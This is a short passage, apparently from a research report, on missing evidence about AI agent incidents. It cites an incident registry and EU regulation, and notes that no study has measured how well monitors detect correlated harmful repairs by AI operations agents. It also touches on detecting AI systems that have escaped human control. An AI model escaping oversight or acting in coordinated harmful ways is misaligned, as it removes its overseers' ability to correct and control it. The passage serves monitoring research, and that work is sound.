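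Current sources don't supply these figures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records, including 380 in which an agent acted, but these totals don't show how many agents acted together in any one record. Other public databases find incidents mainly through the news, which rarely covers failures that a company contained. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market, and that regulators need ongoing information about how agents behave in use.

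No published study is known to have measured how reliably or how early any monitor detects correlated repairs by AI operations agents, or how often it raises false alarms. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which concerns the related problem of detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, acknowledges that its methods cannot be validated without real-world data. Measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 35 harmful bursts of correlated repairs. There is no public case of such a burst so far, so researchers would have to simulate nearly all of them.
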